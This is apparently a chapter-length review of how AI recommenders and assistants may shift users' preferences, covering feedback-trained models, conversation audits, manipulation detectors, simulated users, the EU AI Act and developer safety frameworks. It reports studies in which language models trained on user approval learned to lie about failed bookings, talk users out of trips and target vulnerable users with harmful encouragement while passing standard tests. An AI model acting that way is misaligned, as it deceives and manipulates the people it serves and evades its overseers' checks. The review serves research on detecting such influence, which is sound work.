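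Engagement figures would not reveal whether a recommender is shaping what its users want. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users and its predictions improve, it is hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a way to tell, at least in principle. They say a recommender exploits its influence if it makes some recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. A developer with a simulator could train the recommender both in that world and in one where recommendations can change preferences, then compare the results. The developer would then be examining how the system would have behaved otherwise, instead of how its users would have.

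Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that scoring a system only on immediate results may not stop it from learning to pursue later ones. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earned half a point more at that step but lowered the next step's score by a whole point. Training scored only the current step, so the program should have learned to defect, and with the basic method it did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this method, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points immediately to gain more later.

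A company that tries many versions of an assistant and keeps those with the most returning users would be selecting in a similar way, even if it trained each version only on ratings of single answers. When Krueger and colleagues applied their selection method to a simulated news site, readers' interests changed faster and further than with ordinary training. Moving the copies between environments, so that none benefited later from reward it had given up earlier, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not on the news site.

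In both studies, and in the later simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would change people. The results therefore show only that training can produce systems that exploit such an effect if it exists.

### Language models trained on approval

Developers of AI assistants have traditionally relied on paid raters, but users' reactions are free and plentiful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to train a model directly on its conversations with users, using each user's long-term history and immediate feedback. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods of aligning AI with people's preferences may systematically reward AI for influencing people in questionable ways when those preferences can change.

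Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip and could not see that the booking had failed. They tended to rate it badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling, which meant they would not mind having no ticket. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

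In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2 per cent of them gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage these vulnerable users and gave everyone else ordinary advice. An evaluator reading 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language would not have revealed the problem either, because the model scored the same on them as before training. Adding general safety data to the training improved scores on such tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much.

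These results are good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but weak evidence about slow changes in what people want. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and involved no real users. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

Sharma and colleagues tested a training signal closer to those used for real products. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over a user's judgment and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answers scored highest by a preference model, which predicts how good people would find an answer. Selecting by score made little difference to how often the answers took over the user's judgment. The preference model apparently neither rewarded nor penalised such answers. It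 scored answers one at a time, so the test cannot show the effect of a reward spread over months.

### Reading conversations for signs of influence

A developer can also look for influence in past conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. One Claude model discarded conversations with little bearing on users' beliefs, values or decisions, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It rated the *potential* for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's own values are.

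Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The category for value judgments mostly detects people handing their judgment over to the AI. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe in this category. Most often, the assistant had judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic, and the user had nearly always asked for a verdict. Ruth never asked her assistant what to value. The scheme rates a conversation as only "mild" if the AI may subtly influence someone who remains in charge, so the moderate and severe totals probably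 would not include hers. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they could not have followed her from January to July.

They checked the ratings against human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who called everything mild would be within one level except when the right answer was severe.

Signs that distortion had actually happened were rarer, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. The main sample had no such signs for value judgments. A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated apparently had some, since the researchers report that conversations with these signs received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. In that second sample, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late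 2024 and late 2025. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different users were giving feedback.

It is also unclear how well signs in a transcript predict influence on the reader. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a paper from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, reports a test of this with a data set called PUPPET, in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. For some of them, the assistant had a hidden aim. One question, similar to Ruth's, was whether to spend more time on a career and earn more, or to improve one's quality of life instead. Before and after the conversation, people who chose this question rated how strongly they believed that overworking can improve life outcomes.

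People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100 across all the questions, ignoring direction. The researchers then gave every conversation nine scores, using prompts from earlier methods of detecting manipulation. Eight of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

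Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but the predictions would be little help in judging individuals. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change. The other three models' errors were about as large as those from predicting no change. Newer models may well do better.

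The comparison may understate how well the detectors work, because part of the change in people's ratings is random and can't be predicted from a transcript. Across groups, manipulation also had an effect, as people whose assistant had a harmful hidden aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it promoted. A detector could therefore help compare systems even if it couldn't predict much about any one user. But all of these results are about what people believe rather than what they want.

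### Simulated users

A language model can also play the user. The evaluator could describe Ruth to it, have it talk to the assistant 100 times, and then ask whether it still wants to teach. This takes hours instead of six months and exposes nobody to harm. Williams and colleagues give cost and ethics as reasons for not using real people. The evaluator can also put the same simulated Ruth through the six months twice, once with the assistant and once without, which no human trial can do.

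Researchers have done less to show that simulated users behave like real ones. Williams and colleagues switched to a more capable model for simulating users in one setting because the first simulated users were not realistic enough, but they did not compare the ratings with those of real people. They argued that their results matter as long as a small minority of users would give such ratings. This argument is fair for showing that training can go wrong, but an evaluator who wants to estimate how much users change needs simulated users that match real ones more closely.

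The predictions in the PUPPET study partly test whether models can simulate users. A model that cannot predict how people respond to one conversation is unlikely to simulate six months of conversations accurately. Giving the models details such as each person's age, job and personality made little difference to their predictions. An earlier simulation of a South Korean deliberative poll failed to reproduce how the real participants changed their minds.

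Slow changes are probably the hardest to simulate. The simulated Ruth consists of a description and a record of her conversations. She never has a bad week at work or lunch with a friend who teaches unless the evaluator writes these in. If her description says that she wants to teach, she may hold to the plan more firmly than a person would, or drop it at the first objection because the model playing her tends to agree. If the same model plays both Ruth and the assistant, both may treat a secure salary as a sign of a sensible life from the start, leaving no change to detect.

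The evaluator could test a simulator against a long trial on people. In the four-week companionship trial, people found the warmer chatbots less engaging over time but grew sadder when conversations ended. If simulated users in a copy of the trial changed in the same way, and the model playing them had not seen the results, she would have some reason to trust the simulator to predict slow changes.

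### A European ban that turns on behaviour

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

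The ban's wording about a decision people would not otherwise have taken is close to Dahl's definition of power, and both concern what people do. Ruth's case would probably fall outside the ban. Letting the deadline for teacher training pass might count as a decision, but staying in a decent job is hardly significant harm, and a court might not find an accidental habit purposefully manipulative.

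While the law was still in draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that it should protect preferences as well as behaviour. The two influence each other, so an AI system that learns what people like and changes what it shows them also changes what they like. Their strongest argument is that a system could distort someone's preferences now and harm her through what she does much later, and a law about behaviour would not apply until she acted. They proposed banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences, but the final text mentions only behaviour.

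There is a good case for leaving it that way. A regulator can document a purchase or a missed deadline and compare it with what other people did. To prove that a system had distorted a preference, she would need some idea of the undistorted preference, and Hayward and others doubt that one exists. Franklin and colleagues also define a preference very broadly, as any mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Songs and school lessons change preferences by that definition, so the scope of a ban on distorting preferences would depend on how courts interpreted "manipulate" and "distort". The current ban already covers a changed preference that leads to a harmful decision, however long the decision takes, if the other conditions hold.

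Delay is still a problem, because the cause of a decision becomes harder to prove as more time passes. Lawmakers could keep behaviour as the test for a ban while requiring large developers to measure changes in what users want and publish the results.

Franklin and colleagues would also use more evidence about the system. They would call a technique purposefully manipulative if training rewarded the influence, the system's behaviour was systematically directed at the outcome, and people were largely unaware of how it was influencing them. Under this definition, a regulator could ask what the training score counted and over what period, without having to find an employee who meant to manipulate anyone. They concede that people can sometimes see manipulation happening, as with guilt trips, so a lack of awareness is only a rough guide.

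### What developers' own frameworks cover

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that list which dangerous capabilities they test for and what precautions follow. They revise these frameworks often and have differed in how they treat manipulation.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. It does not separately mention changing what people want.

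OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, in 2023, had tracked it as one of four kinds of risk. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion because Anthropic judged that the capability was not yet well enough understood. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, however, Anthropic tells the model not to influence people in ways that bypass their reason.

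Thresholds for severe harm make sense for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. But they are likely to miss an assistant that slightly changes what each of its users wants without anyone misusing it. Rules about a model's conduct address that problem more directly, though a developer still has to check whether the model follows them.

### From tendency to effect, and back

A system's tendencies are weak evidence of its effect on people. Counting suspicious sentences can overstate or understate that effect. Google DeepMind's model was about as persuasive on public policy without instructions to manipulate as with them, and the biased writing suggestions changed attitudes while looking harmless.

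The reverse inference is no safer, since accurate figures or a missing option can also produce a gap between users and the control group. A trial can also find no gap even though the system has a harmful tendency. Suppose an assistant lowers the wish to change jobs by three points among the most suggestible 2 per cent of users and does not affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.06 points, and a trial with 2,000 people in each group would probably miss it because its margin of error is about 0.12 points. An evaluator who knew which users to look for might find the difference in treatment in the transcripts.

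She could use a trial with users to calibrate measurements of the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the assistant praises secure salaries in 30 per cent of its conversations about careers, and a trial finds that this praise accounts for the whole five-point gap between users and the control group. If the next version praises them in 6 per cent of those conversations, she could predict a gap of about one point without waiting another six months. This assumes that the effect is proportional to how often the assistant gives such praise, which she could check by including a version with an intermediate rate in the original trial.

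The prediction would cover only that habit. A new version might stop praising salaries and start asking everyone about their mortgage, and the count would fall while the influence stayed the same. Training the model to lower the count might cause this, just as filtering out the booking assistant's lies taught it to talk people out of their trips.
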